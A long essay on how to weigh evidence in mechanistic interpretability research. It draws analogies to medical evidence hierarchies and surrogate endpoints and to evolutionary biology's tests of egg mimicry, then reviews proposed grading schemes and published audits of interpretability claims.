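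The two sides also disagree about CAST. Howick counts it among the cases in which a trial overturned mechanistic reasoning. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that doctors had hardly examined the mechanistic evidence, and that this evidence gave little reason to trust the surrogate. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a third view, from the philosopher Bennett Holman, who sees the case as an example of drug companies' influence on research and not as a reason to prefer statistics to mechanisms. A closer look at the evidence might well have kept doctors from prescribing the drugs so widely. But only a comparison of deaths could settle whether suppressing the beats with these drugs saved lives.

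Complexity remains the main objection to mechanistic evidence. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* discusses the philosopher Miriam Solomon's argument that each advance in understanding cystic fibrosis revealed more complexity and made treatment effects no easier to predict. The paper replies that such complexity defeats mechanistic reasoning only when that reasoning is used alone, since the same knowledge can still support a conclusion when combined with clinical studies.

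Other critics object to ranking evidence at all. Blunt (2015), in *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that hierarchies lead doctors to judge studies in isolation and to rely on average effects. A drug that adds ten points to the health scores of half its patients and takes six from the other half helps by two points on average. A perfect trial could measure that average precisely, but a doctor would still need to know which half a patient belonged to. Blunt also applies this criticism to GRADE, although GRADE's adjustments protect it from some older objections to ranking studies by their design. Blunt wants evidence-based medicine to abandon hierarchies. That seems too strong, since readers still need some way to tell a confounded comparison from a controlled one.

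### London's argument about AI

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable, on the grounds that medicine's own knowledge of mechanisms is patchy. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) identifies three properties that London finds in both drugs and machine learning. Knowledge of a drug's benefits often consists of associations, is not based on a theory and does not explain the mechanism. Doctors can still rely on the drug because trials have tested its effects. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation for AI too, and that insisting on simpler models could harm patients if those models are less accurate.

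Ratti and Zuchowski point out that the three shared properties do not guarantee that methods from medicine will work for AI. They think the comparison is useful because it suggests a research strategy, much as treating DNA as a code gave biologists new questions to investigate. Drug testing identifies the doses, patients and outcomes for which a drug works. The counterpart for AI, which they call a learning ensemble, would record the conditions under which developers built and tested a system, how well it performed, and what people may use it for.

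Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. The prediction matched the data because hospitals gave such patients intensive care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. They treat this as a mismatch between the system and its purpose, which better documentation could have revealed without a simpler model. They give explanation tools a limited role, because these can expose a shortcut but do not provide positive evidence that a system works.

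CAST supports London's argument, since the researchers discovered the harm by counting deaths and did not need to know how the drugs caused it. But the argument requires an outcome that people can test. Developers have no equivalent count for how a model will act in situations that nobody can stage in advance. The argument is also about when people can rely on a system, so it does not lower the standard of evidence for claims about how the system works.

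### Where the comparison fails

Medical hierarchies rank evidence for effects, usually the effect of a treatment, and the mechanism is one reason to believe that the effect exists. In interpretability the mechanism is often the conclusion, so the low rank of mechanistic reasoning in medicine does not mean that circuit studies are weak evidence. A randomised trial can establish an effect without showing how the treatment works, just as an ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it does. Circuit studies are closer to what Parkkinen and colleagues call mechanistic studies, such as laboratory experiments and medical imaging, which examine the steps between cause and effect.

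The lesson from medicine applies once someone uses a mechanism to predict an effect. "This feature represents deception" is a claim about a mechanism, but anyone who then claims that removing the feature will make the model honest is predicting the effect of a treatment, and needs to measure the model's honesty after removing it.

Networks also make controlled comparison much easier. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so doctors compare groups and randomise to make them alike. A researcher can run the same network on the same input with and without an edit, with nothing else changed. This removes the main reason for putting randomised trials above other designs. An ablation study of one network resembles an n-of-1 trial, with many inputs in place of repeated treatments. It can provide excellent evidence about that network, but little about other networks trained the same way.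 Interventions on training are closer to ordinary trials, because their results vary by random seed, so researchers need several runs in each group.

Being able to copy a network exactly does not solve the other problems on GRADE's list. An effect measured on three seeds is imprecise, and a result from GPT-2 small is indirect evidence about a frontier model. Networks deliberately trained to have flaws, the counterpart of animal models, also provide indirect evidence. Researchers may also publish only the circuits that worked. Some of medicine's safeguards, such as blinding, carry over directly. The annotators who looked for themes in BERT's neurons did not know which sets of sentences were random, just as assessors in a good trial do not know who received the drug.

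### Surrogates in interpretability

Probe accuracy and SAE reconstruction often serve as surrogate endpoints, which are easy measurements that researchers use in place of outcomes that are harder to measure, such as whether a model uses a piece of information or whether an SAE has found the model's real features. The evidence that they track those outcomes is poor. Elazar and colleagues found no detectable link between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the information harmed the model's performance. Most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data missed nearly all the true features, despite reconstructing the data fairly well.

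To validate a surrogate, researchers would have to show that changes which improve it also improve the outcome. A correlation across existing cases is not enough, since extra heartbeats also predicted death. Researchers could train many SAEs with different designs, then test whether those with better reconstruction also predict the effects of edits more accurately. A design change might improve reconstruction but make the features worse in some other way, and that harm corresponds to $c$ in the equation for the drugs.

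Researchers using probes often don't need a surrogate, because they can often remove the information from a network and test its behaviour the same day. CAST, by comparison, took months of follow-up and many deaths to measure its real outcome. SAEs are harder to check because nobody has a list of a real model's true features. Researchers have such a list only for artificial activations they built themselves.

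## How evolutionary biology tests claims about function

Evolutionary biologists ask what a trait does for an animal and why its ancestors came to have it, usually long after it evolved. Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who examine a trained network face a similar problem. Her essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* compares the evidence on grammar-following attention heads with a century of research on bird eggs. The essay takes its biology from a popular book, and the original studies differ from it in several places.

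### The prinia's eggs

The eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, differ in background colour and markings from one female to the next. According to Saphra's essay, European scientists first thought the markings were camouflage. Camouflage is a common explanation for speckled eggs, but *Egg Speckling Patterns Do Not Advertise Offspring Quality or Influence Male Provisioning* points out that great tits also lay speckled eggs, even though they nest in holes and cover the eggs with nest material. Camouflage also doesn't obviously explain why neighbouring prinias lay eggs that look different.

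The cuckoo finch is a brood parasite, which means it lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Its eggs resemble the prinia's, and its chick usually outcompetes all the prinia's own young. In 1918, Charles Swynnerton suggested a reason for females of a host species to lay eggs that differ from one another's. Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, restate his idea that if females lay distinctive eggs, a parasite's egg that passes in one nest will stand out in most others.

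Researchers can test part of this idea by swapping eggs. In Zambia, Spottiswoode and Stevens (*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, 2011) replaced one egg in each prinia nest with an egg from another prinia and watched the nest for three days. Birds that rejected the foreign egg punctured it and threw it out. In similar experiments, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (*Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, 2026) found that prinias accepted about half of the foreign eggs. The birds were more likely to reject an egg the more it differed from their own in colour and in how much of it was marked. The effect is clearest in another host, the zitting cisticola, whose eggs come in six distinct types. These birds rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type.

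Prinias don't use every visible difference to tell their own eggs from cuckoo finch eggs. Prinia eggs have fine scribbled lines that cuckoo finch eggs lack, but when researchers painted scribbles onto cuckoo finch eggs, the prinias treated eggs with and without scribbles alike (*Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, 2023). A network may likewise make no use of information that a probe can detect.

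Saphra's list of evidence omits egg swaps, which are interventions on living birds. Egg swaps show that distinctive eggs help prinias today, but not that parasites caused the eggs to become distinctive.

### Comparing species

If parasites drove the change, species that they target should have more distinctive eggs than related species that they leave alone. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, compared 12 species that parasites use in their part of Zambia with 10 that they do not. They measured how unpredictable the eggs of each species were, using a quantity called entropy. For two normally distributed traits, such as spot size and background colour, it is

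$$H = \log(\sigma_1\sigma_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-r^2) + \text{constant}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the traits' standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between them. A species can therefore make its eggs harder to copy by varying each trait more or by combining the traits less predictably. Lowering $r$ from 0.9 to 0 raises $H$ as much as multiplying one standard deviation by 2.3.

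Entropy was higher in the parasitised species, mainly because their traits were less correlated. Their individual traits also varied more, but that difference was no longer significant when the researchers changed which species counted as parasitised. Classifying species this way is a weak point of all such comparisons, since a species without parasites now may have had them in the past.

Medina, Troscianko and colleagues (2016), in *Brood Parasitism Is Linked to Egg Pattern Diversity within and among Species*, found a link in Australian songbirds too. But Caves and colleagues (2021) describe the comparative evidence across the wider literature as mixed, a less favourable assessment than in Saphra's essay, which describes the case for Swynnerton's hypothesis as indisputable.

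The essay also claims that egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where brood parasitism is ancient, than in Europe, where it is more recent, or in North America, which supposedly has no obligate brood parasites (birds that never raise their own young). But North America has cowbirds, and *A review of the cues used for rejecting foreign eggs* (Fulmer and Hauber, 2022) lists them among the brood parasites of the Americas. The comparison might still hold if it were limited to parasites that mimic their hosts' eggs, which cowbirds generally do not.

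Each continent has its own species, climate and predators, so the continents are closer to different models trained for different lengths of time. Saphra treats them as if they were checkpoints from one evolutionary history, but comparing them gives correlational evidence, which is weaker than following one lineage over time.

### Birds without cuckoos

People have accidentally created a better test by moving host species to places without their parasites. The village weaver, an African bird, is a host of the diederik cuckoo, which mimics its eggs. People took weavers from West Africa to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than 200 years ago, and from southern Africa to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a parasite that mimics weaver eggs.

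David Lahti compared the island birds with their source populations in a 2005 study. On both islands, the eggs of different females had become more alike, while the eggs within one clutch had become less alike. Both changes make a foreign egg harder to spot. In the essay, Saphra credits Australian ornithologists with finding that such birds gradually lose their intricate markings, but Lahti worked at the University of Michigan and found that the eggs had become less distinctive, not that they had lost their markings.

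A follow-up, *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism* (Lahti, 2006), tested whether the birds had also lost the ability to recognise foreign eggs. Lahti replaced eggs in 394 nests across the two islands and the two source regions. Island birds rejected fewer eggs because the foreign eggs looked more like their own. Lahti found no significant decline in recognition after accounting for this similarity, even though the birds had spent about 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola. One possible reason is that a behaviour does little harm if the bird rarely has occasion to use it.

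The islands differ from Africa in more than their parasites, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Lahti (2008), in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color*, found that island eggs had become a more intense blue-green and proposed that they were adapting to sunlight. A few founding birds could also have carried an unusual selection of egg types, but eggs lost their distinctiveness on two islands with different founders, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

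Leiothrixes, songbirds that people released in Hawaii several times between 1911 and 1937, are a third case that fits. In *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes in a cuckoo host*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014) found that the birds' egg rejection had not changed but their egg colours had become less distinctive, although one measure of the eggs' markings had changed in the opposite direction.

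The results of egg-rejection tests can also depend on the type of egg used. Plain prinias in Taiwan rejected only 4.8% of white model eggs, compared with 63.6% on the mainland, so they seemed to have nearly lost the ability to recognize foreign eggs. *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations* reports tests with real eggs and concludes that the birds still had this ability but the model eggs had failed to reveal it. Ablation results can similarly depend on what a researcher substitutes for an attention head's output.

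### Spandrels and vestigial structures

Biologists have not always tested their explanations of function carefully. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused many of their colleagues of inventing a use for every trait. They wrote that biologists usually split an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each. If one story failed, biologists looked for another and accepted it because it was plausible.

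The title refers to the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where the arches meet. San Marco's mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them. In biology, a spandrel is a trait that arose as a side effect of something else. Saphra's essay mentions the human chin as a proposed example. A vestigial structure, such as the human tailbone, once had a use and has lost it. The island weavers' ability to recognise foreign eggs may be becoming vestigial.

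Queller (1995) replied to the attack by parodying its rhetoric in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had given a more practical answer in 1983. He agreed that many adaptive explanations were careless but argued that asking what a structure is for had repeatedly led to discoveries. He thought biologists should test possible functions before falling back on chance, because chance is so hard to demonstrate. The research on eggs supports this view. Swynnerton's hypothesis predicted which eggs prinias would reject and what would happen to the eggs of hosts that escaped their parasites, and either prediction could have failed.

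Saphra suggests that networks contain both kinds of leftover structure. Class-selective neurons in image classifiers are the best-known candidates for vestigial ones. Two interventions can help to identify leftovers, one during training and one afterwards:

| Harm from blocking it during training? | Harm from removing it afterwards? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network needed it to learn and still uses it |
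| Yes | No | Vestigial: it helped with learning but is no longer in use |
| No | Yes | The network uses it but could have learned another solution |
| No | No | Spandrel: a side effect with no use |

Real results are often harder to interpret, because removing a vestigial head can still do damage, and backup components can hide the loss of a head that the network uses. It may also be impossible to block a spandrel on its own, just as an architect cannot keep the arches and the dome without the spaces between them.

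### Replaying evolution

Biologists can rarely rerun evolutionary history, but they can do it on a small scale with microbes. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. The bacteria grow in flasks, and researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can thaw an ancestor and let it evolve again.

The flasks contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on it. Either an extremely rare mutation had occurred, or earlier mutations had made the change possible. If a single rare mutation was enough, it should have been equally likely at any point in the population's history.

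Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported the test in 2008. They regrew cells from many points in that population's past. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Some appeared among descendants of later samples. The researchers concluded that by generation 20,000, long before the bacteria visibly changed, at least one mutation had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

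A saved checkpoint is the equivalent of the frozen sample. Suppose one of 20 training runs develops an unusual circuit by step 50,000. A researcher could restart ten copies from each of several earlier checkpoints, shuffling the remaining training data differently for each copy. If no copies from step 5,000 develop the circuit but nine from step 10,000 do, something between those steps made it likely. To continue training properly, the researcher also needs the saved state of the training algorithm, such as its running averages of past gradients.

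Jonathan Frankle and colleagues used this kind of branching on image classifiers in 2020. They trained copies of a partly trained network on differently ordered data, then checked whether the error rate stayed low when they blended the weights of two finished copies. For standard classifiers, the error rate stayed low if the copies had separated after an early stage of training. After that point, the order of the data no longer led the networks to very different solutions.

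Checkpoints can also provide evidence without a restart. In The Gradient, Saphra describes text classifiers whose training runs ended in separate clusters that generalised differently. One possible explanation is that one cluster contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints counted against this by showing that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly tied to it as training continued. Restarting those models with new data orders would test directly whether they could still switch clusters.

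Researchers can replay a network's training more precisely than the evolution of bacteria. With the same seed, data and software, they can often repeat a training run almost exactly, so they can make one change and attribute the difference to it. Lenski's team couldn't repeat the mutations in its bacteria, so it had to compare how often an outcome occurred.

### How it works and why it arose

In 1961 Mayr distinguished two kinds of cause in biology. A warbler flies south on a particular night because the days are shorter and the weather has turned cold, which Mayr called proximate causes. It also flies south because its ancestors would have starved if they had stayed, which is an ultimate cause. The two explanations do not compete. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided the subject into four questions:

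| Question | Prinia's eggs | Grammar-following heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How does the bird's body produce the markings? | How do the heads find a word's grammatical partner? |
| Present value | Do distinctive eggs help a female reject parasites? | Does the trained model predict words better because of the heads? |
| Individual development | How does a young bird acquire this ability? | How did the heads form during training? |
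| Evolution | Why did distinctive eggs spread? | Why did training favour the heads? |

The last two questions are about the same process for a network, because a network is a single individual whose whole history is its training. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that most interpretability research examines how a model works, whereas Saphra wants to know why it works that way. Biderman and colleagues also complain that the field neglects the ultimate cause of the structures it finds.

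These distinctions help show that evidence from training outranks an intervention on a finished model when the claim is about why a structure exists. Switching off a head after training cannot show whether it formed because it was useful or as a side effect, just as swapping prinia eggs cannot show what made them distinctive.

There is a good argument for testing a claim about what a model uses today by intervening on the finished model. A network's output depends only on its input, its weights and the procedure for running it, so two networks with identical weights use the same mechanism, even if they learned it in different ways. History can also mislead. Someone who knew only that the island weavers had lived without egg-mimicking parasites for over a century might have guessed that they could no longer recognise foreign eggs, and it took an experiment on living birds to show that they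 still could.

The argument for using a training history is that it can help researchers choose between circuits when several pass the same tests on a finished model. If one candidate circuit formed at the same time as the behaviour in many runs, while another formed much later, the first is a better explanation of how the behaviour began. But the network may have switched to the second circuit afterwards, so researchers still have to test the finished model.

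Interventions on the finished model should therefore count for more than training evidence in claims about present use. If an ablation gives an ambiguous result, the first thing to try is usually a better-controlled ablation. Training evidence becomes more valuable when every available intervention has the same weakness, or when someone wants to predict what the next training run will produce.

### Where training differs from evolution

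Saphra concedes in The Gradient that gradient descent is not literally evolution, and some of the differences limit the comparison. Evolution works on a population whose members vary at random, and those that leave more offspring pass on more of their traits. Ordinary training has no population or offspring. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly to reduce the loss, so useful changes don't depend on random mutation.

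Useless structures also disappear differently in animals and networks. In animals, random mutations can damage a trait that selection no longer maintains, and selection removes the trait faster if it lowers fitness. In a network, a weight that has no effect on the loss has zero gradient, so it may stay as it is unless training includes weight decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a common form of weight decay multiplies an unused weight by $1 - 0.00001$ per step. After 100,000 steps, the weight would still have about 37% of its original size. Vestigial structures could therefore last through much of a training run, but for a different reason than the one Lahti suggested for the weavers.

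Prinias and cuckoo finches also evolve in response to each other. When prinias become better at spotting foreign eggs, selection favours cuckoo finches whose eggs are better copies. A fixed set of training text does not change in response to the model, although some other forms of training involve an opponent that adapts.

Biologists rely on comparisons between species and on accidental introductions partly because they can't breed prinias for thousands of generations with and without cuckoo finches. Interpretability researchers can run the equivalent experiment on small networks by retraining them, so many kinds of indirect evidence are most useful for large models that they can't afford to retrain.

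## Grading schemes proposed for interpretability, and audits of published papers

Interpretability has no agreed equivalent of GRADE, the system that medical reviewers use to rate evidence. Some researchers have proposed grading schemes, and others have audited published papers to check whether the evidence supports their claims. All the proposed schemes require at least an intervention to support a claim that a model uses a component. They differ on what else a claim needs, so the same circuit can rate well under one scheme and poorly under another.

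### Five tiers and a weakest link

Mechanistic Validity, which draws on GRADE and Bradford Hill, sorts claims into five tiers. Each tier adds requirements to the one before, and a claim must meet all of them to move up.

| Tier | What the claim needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined component, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement | An SAE feature that is active mainly on nouns |
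| Causally suggestive | A large effect when researchers remove the component, bigger than for a random set of the same size | Most published circuits |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, specificity, a reliable measurement, and the same result across at least two of prompts, ablation methods and seeds | A GPT-2 circuit for judging which number is greater |
| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, and the same result on two new sets of prompts or two model sizes | Induction heads |
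| Validated (within scope) | A known function for every component, a numerical prediction that came true after researchers had stated it, and a test of where the mechanism stops working | The small network that adds modulo 113 |

A claim also has to hold up on five kinds of validity. Construct validity is about whether the named component is a coherent thing, and internal validity about whether it causes the behaviour. External validity covers other prompts, models and interventions, measurement validity covers the reliability of the numbers, and interpretive validity covers the story told about them. Each sets a ceiling $c_i$ on the tier, and the lowest ceiling decides:

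$$\text{tier} = \min(c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4, c_5)$$

Suppose the ceilings are 4, 4, 3, 5 and 1, with the 1 for an unreliable measurement. The average is 3.4, but the claim stays in the lowest tier. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, this rule prevents researchers from raising a claim's grade by adding more evidence of one type. It also loses information, since two claims in the same tier can have quite different gaps. A full verdict therefore includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the scope, and what the claim would need to reach the next tier.

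Two verdicts lie outside the tiers. A claim is disconfirmed if its prediction fails or if the finding is an artefact of the measurement. It is underdetermined if several explanations fit the evidence about equally well. The guide illustrates this with a circuit that fills in argument names in a program's documentation. The circuit might track which variable is which, or it might copy from a fixed position. Testing it on prompts for which the two accounts predict different outputs would distinguish them, but nobody has run that test.

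### Dimensions, principles and guidelines

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions with no tiers. Attribution faithfulness is whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, and stability is whether the finding holds under new seeds, settings and rewordings. Causal validity combines necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The last dimension, human interpretability, has no counterpart in the tiers. To measure it, researchers would ask people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation.

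The proposal includes formulas, which makes it more concrete than most. If $s(S,B)$ is the average effect on behaviour $B$ of intervening on components $S$, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

where the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation costs 3 points on the target and 0.5 on each of two controls, specificity is 3/4, or 0.75. With ten such controls it would be 3/8, or 0.375, although the component is the same. A specificity score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of controls.

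The necessity formula has a similar weakness because it doesn't correct for guessing. It is one minus the ratio of the ablated score to the original score. If a model is right 90% of the time on a two-way choice and an ablation reduces it to chance, the necessity score is only 1 − 50/90, or 0.44. The formula works better with logit differences, which are zero when the model has no preference. Barez and colleagues present their metrics as a starting point and admit that thresholds for success may be arbitrary. They also say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, which suggests that few circuits would get past the second tier.

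Hu and colleagues offer questions for researchers to return to as evidence comes in:

- How much does the result depend on the way it was measured?
- Is a neuron, a circuit or something larger the right thing to explain the behaviour?
- Does the network use the information it represents?
- What operation does the component perform?
- How do the components depend on each other?
- What stays the same across models and conditions?

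Experiments on mice show why the question about dependence needs its own evidence. Before a delayed movement, activity in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Each half could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone. Hu and colleagues do not want a fixed checklist, because an answer to one question can change the answer to another. For example, if a circuit's heads differ between seeds while its algorithm stays the same, it may have been a mistake to identify the circuit by its heads.

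Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the research community to write its own guidelines. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results, criticisms and debate about guidelines. Software would trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

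Their worked example is an imaginary audit of a study of a model that flags signs of a heart attack. The study's code, data and baselines all pass, but the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". If patching a component raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3, the model is no closer to choosing "urgent". When the auditors measure the difference between the two words' logits instead, several components that looked important have almost no effect, and the auditors reject the study's main claim.

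Lan and colleagues also sketch letter grades, from A to E, for how close a circuit is to having no removable parts, as an illustration rather than a finished scale. In another demonstration, a language model checked a simplified account of the name circuit against a checklist. The account passed on most items, but it lacked evidence from several random initialisations and did not explore what happens when two components tie for removal. The checklist did not include specificity. A well-written account can also pass such a check easily, because the tool reads only the account.

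In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction, test it blind on held-out models, and only then intervene and check whether the claim generalises.

### One circuit, two verdicts

Few circuits have had as much scrutiny as the one that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* places it in the second tier, close to the third. The evidence for necessity and sufficiency is strong but depends on the ablation method, and the original paper gave no confidence interval for its main result, that the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. Specificity is the largest gap. The case study describes a hypothetical experiment that removes each of three circuits in turn and tests the model on four tasks, and researchers have reported only one of the twelve results.

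The case study also lists training history and other models as untested. The original paper tested neither, but the guide says a verdict should cover all the evidence on a claim. Tigges and colleagues have since traced circuits for the same task through the training of Pythia models, and Merullo and colleagues have found a similar circuit in a larger GPT-2. Neither result would raise the tier while specificity remains open. Merullo's might count against specificity, because the larger model used about 78% of the same key heads to name colours. If GPT-2 small does the same, "a circuit for indirect objects" is too narrow a description, and the claim should be about choosing one item from several in the text.

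Saphra's grid, which sorts evidence by study design and by whether it comes from a finished model or from training, leads to a different list of gaps:

| Evidence | Under the tiers | Under the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the heads harms the task | Needed for tier 2, and met | Fills the causal cell for finished models |
| The circuit works with other heads ablated | Needed for tier 3, and met under mean ablation | No separate cell |
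| Other tasks survive when the heads are removed | Needed for tier 3, and untested | No separate cell |
| Sibling models with stronger heads do the task better | Not required | Correlational cell, empty |
| The heads appear as the ability does | Optional | Observational cell for development, filled only for other models |
| Blocking the heads during training prevents the ability | Not required | Causal cell for development, empty |

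A researcher following the tiers would next remove the 26 heads and test GPT-2 small on other tasks, which would take an afternoon, while one following the grid would train new models in which the heads could not form. GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints, so researchers cannot fill in the grid's developmental cells for that model.

A claim could in principle reach the top tier without any evidence from training, because training history can count as one of the converging methods but is not required. The grid, by contrast, puts an ablation that damages only the name task in the same cell as one that damages everything, although the two support very different claims.

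The evidence that class-selective neurons help image classifiers learn early in training comes from interventions on training, the strongest design in the grid. But a claim that the finished network relies on these neurons would stay in the lowest tier, because removing them does less damage than removing random neurons. Both verdicts are reasonable, because one is about learning and the other about present use. The tiers suit a claim that GPT-2 small uses particular attention heads to choose a name, but not a claim that models need such heads to learn the task.

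### Claims worded more strongly than their evidence

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's causal ladder. Probing is on the first rung, and they placed the wording "the model encodes number" on the third, so a probing result described that way has a gap of two rungs. Activation patching is on the second rung. Calling its result "the circuit" is a third-rung claim, because "the" can imply that there is no other circuit, so the gap is one.

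Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space does not explain the gaps. Circuit papers had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial coding under human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the coding from fixed instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 finding 42% this time. All seven models agreed on which rung the wording belonged on for only about a third of the claims. The estimate of "about half" therefore depends considerably on the coder.

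The share of claims with a gap also depends on how their wording is interpreted. When Joshi and colleagues treated 12 claims as having no gap, because the gap came only from conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47%. Hedges did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The coding instructions put "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist they recommend to other researchers uses "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Under the checklist, a probing study that used "encodes" would have no gap. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The audit shows that a reader could easily take many claims to mean more than the experiments support.

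### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For example, if researchers patch a direction and conclude that the network normally uses it, they assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. A large patching effect doesn't test this assumption, which Makelov and colleagues showed can fail.

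One coder read ten papers, chosen to cover circuits, SAEs, probing and methods that match a network to an algorithm. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part. The other two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, separated them.

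Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds little evidence, because they read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract would not contain the section. They often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. They counted between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers as using a score in place of an assumption, depending on how strictly one resolves the disagreements.

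Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, to name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, authors would list the assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain what would change if one failed. For the name circuit, the assumptions would include that the heads account for every pathway and that patching does not activate others.

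A paper can lack the section and still address the problem. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported sets of heads for which it was not. Lin and Liu also fault them for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but Makelov and colleagues published a year after Wang and colleagues. An explicit list of assumptions might still have helped, since a reader could have noticed the untested one before anyone showed it could fail.

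### Running the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked whether the experiments themselves worked in 30 interpretability projects: ten replications and ten open-ended studies by AI agents, and ten code repositories written by people. Their AI evaluator, MechEvalAgent, read the reports, ran the code and tested the findings on new models or data. It answered yes-or-no questions about coherence, reproducibility and generality.

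Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The report on one AI-generated replication of the name circuit said the results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. One of the human-written repositories lacked the code for two of its paper's experiments.

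These percentages are not error rates for published research, because AI agents produced two thirds of the projects and some failures were as minor as a missing package or repetitive code. Having many checks also makes at least one failure likely. A project with ten independent checks and a 10% chance of failing each would have a 65% chance of failing at least one. The evaluator also ran three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any run.

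The comparison with human reviewers is more useful. Three of the researchers reviewed the projects, with one reviewer per project, and found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and 51 others. The 20 it missed included a reported effect that came from one task instead of the average over all tasks. When it could not run the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. Checking code this way can catch a false number, but a reproducible ablation may still not support the claim based on it.

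### Ranking designs or combining them

Saphra's grid ranks designs, while the upper tiers of Mechanistic Validity depend on agreement between methods that could fail in different ways. Part of the case for agreement is probabilistic. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a test passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Passing the test raises the chance to 50%. Passing a second, equally good test with unrelated errors raises it to 80%. But if the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, it will pass whatever the first one passed, and the chance stays at 50%.

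Most evidence for the name circuit comes from related forms of ablation and patching, so its tests are closer to the second case. Analysis of the weights adds some independent support by showing that the name movers are built to copy names. Mechanistic Validity estimates the overlap between the heads that the two approaches identify at about 0.61, where 1 is complete agreement. Nobody has checked whether the two approaches agree as well about unrelated circuits. If they do, that would suggest that they favour the same conspicuous heads whatever the circuit.

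Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. Mechanistic Validity gives more weight to components that every method finds than to those that only some find. But zero and resample ablation can give different results for the same connection and both be correct, so keeping only the connections that both methods find could drop one that the model depends on.

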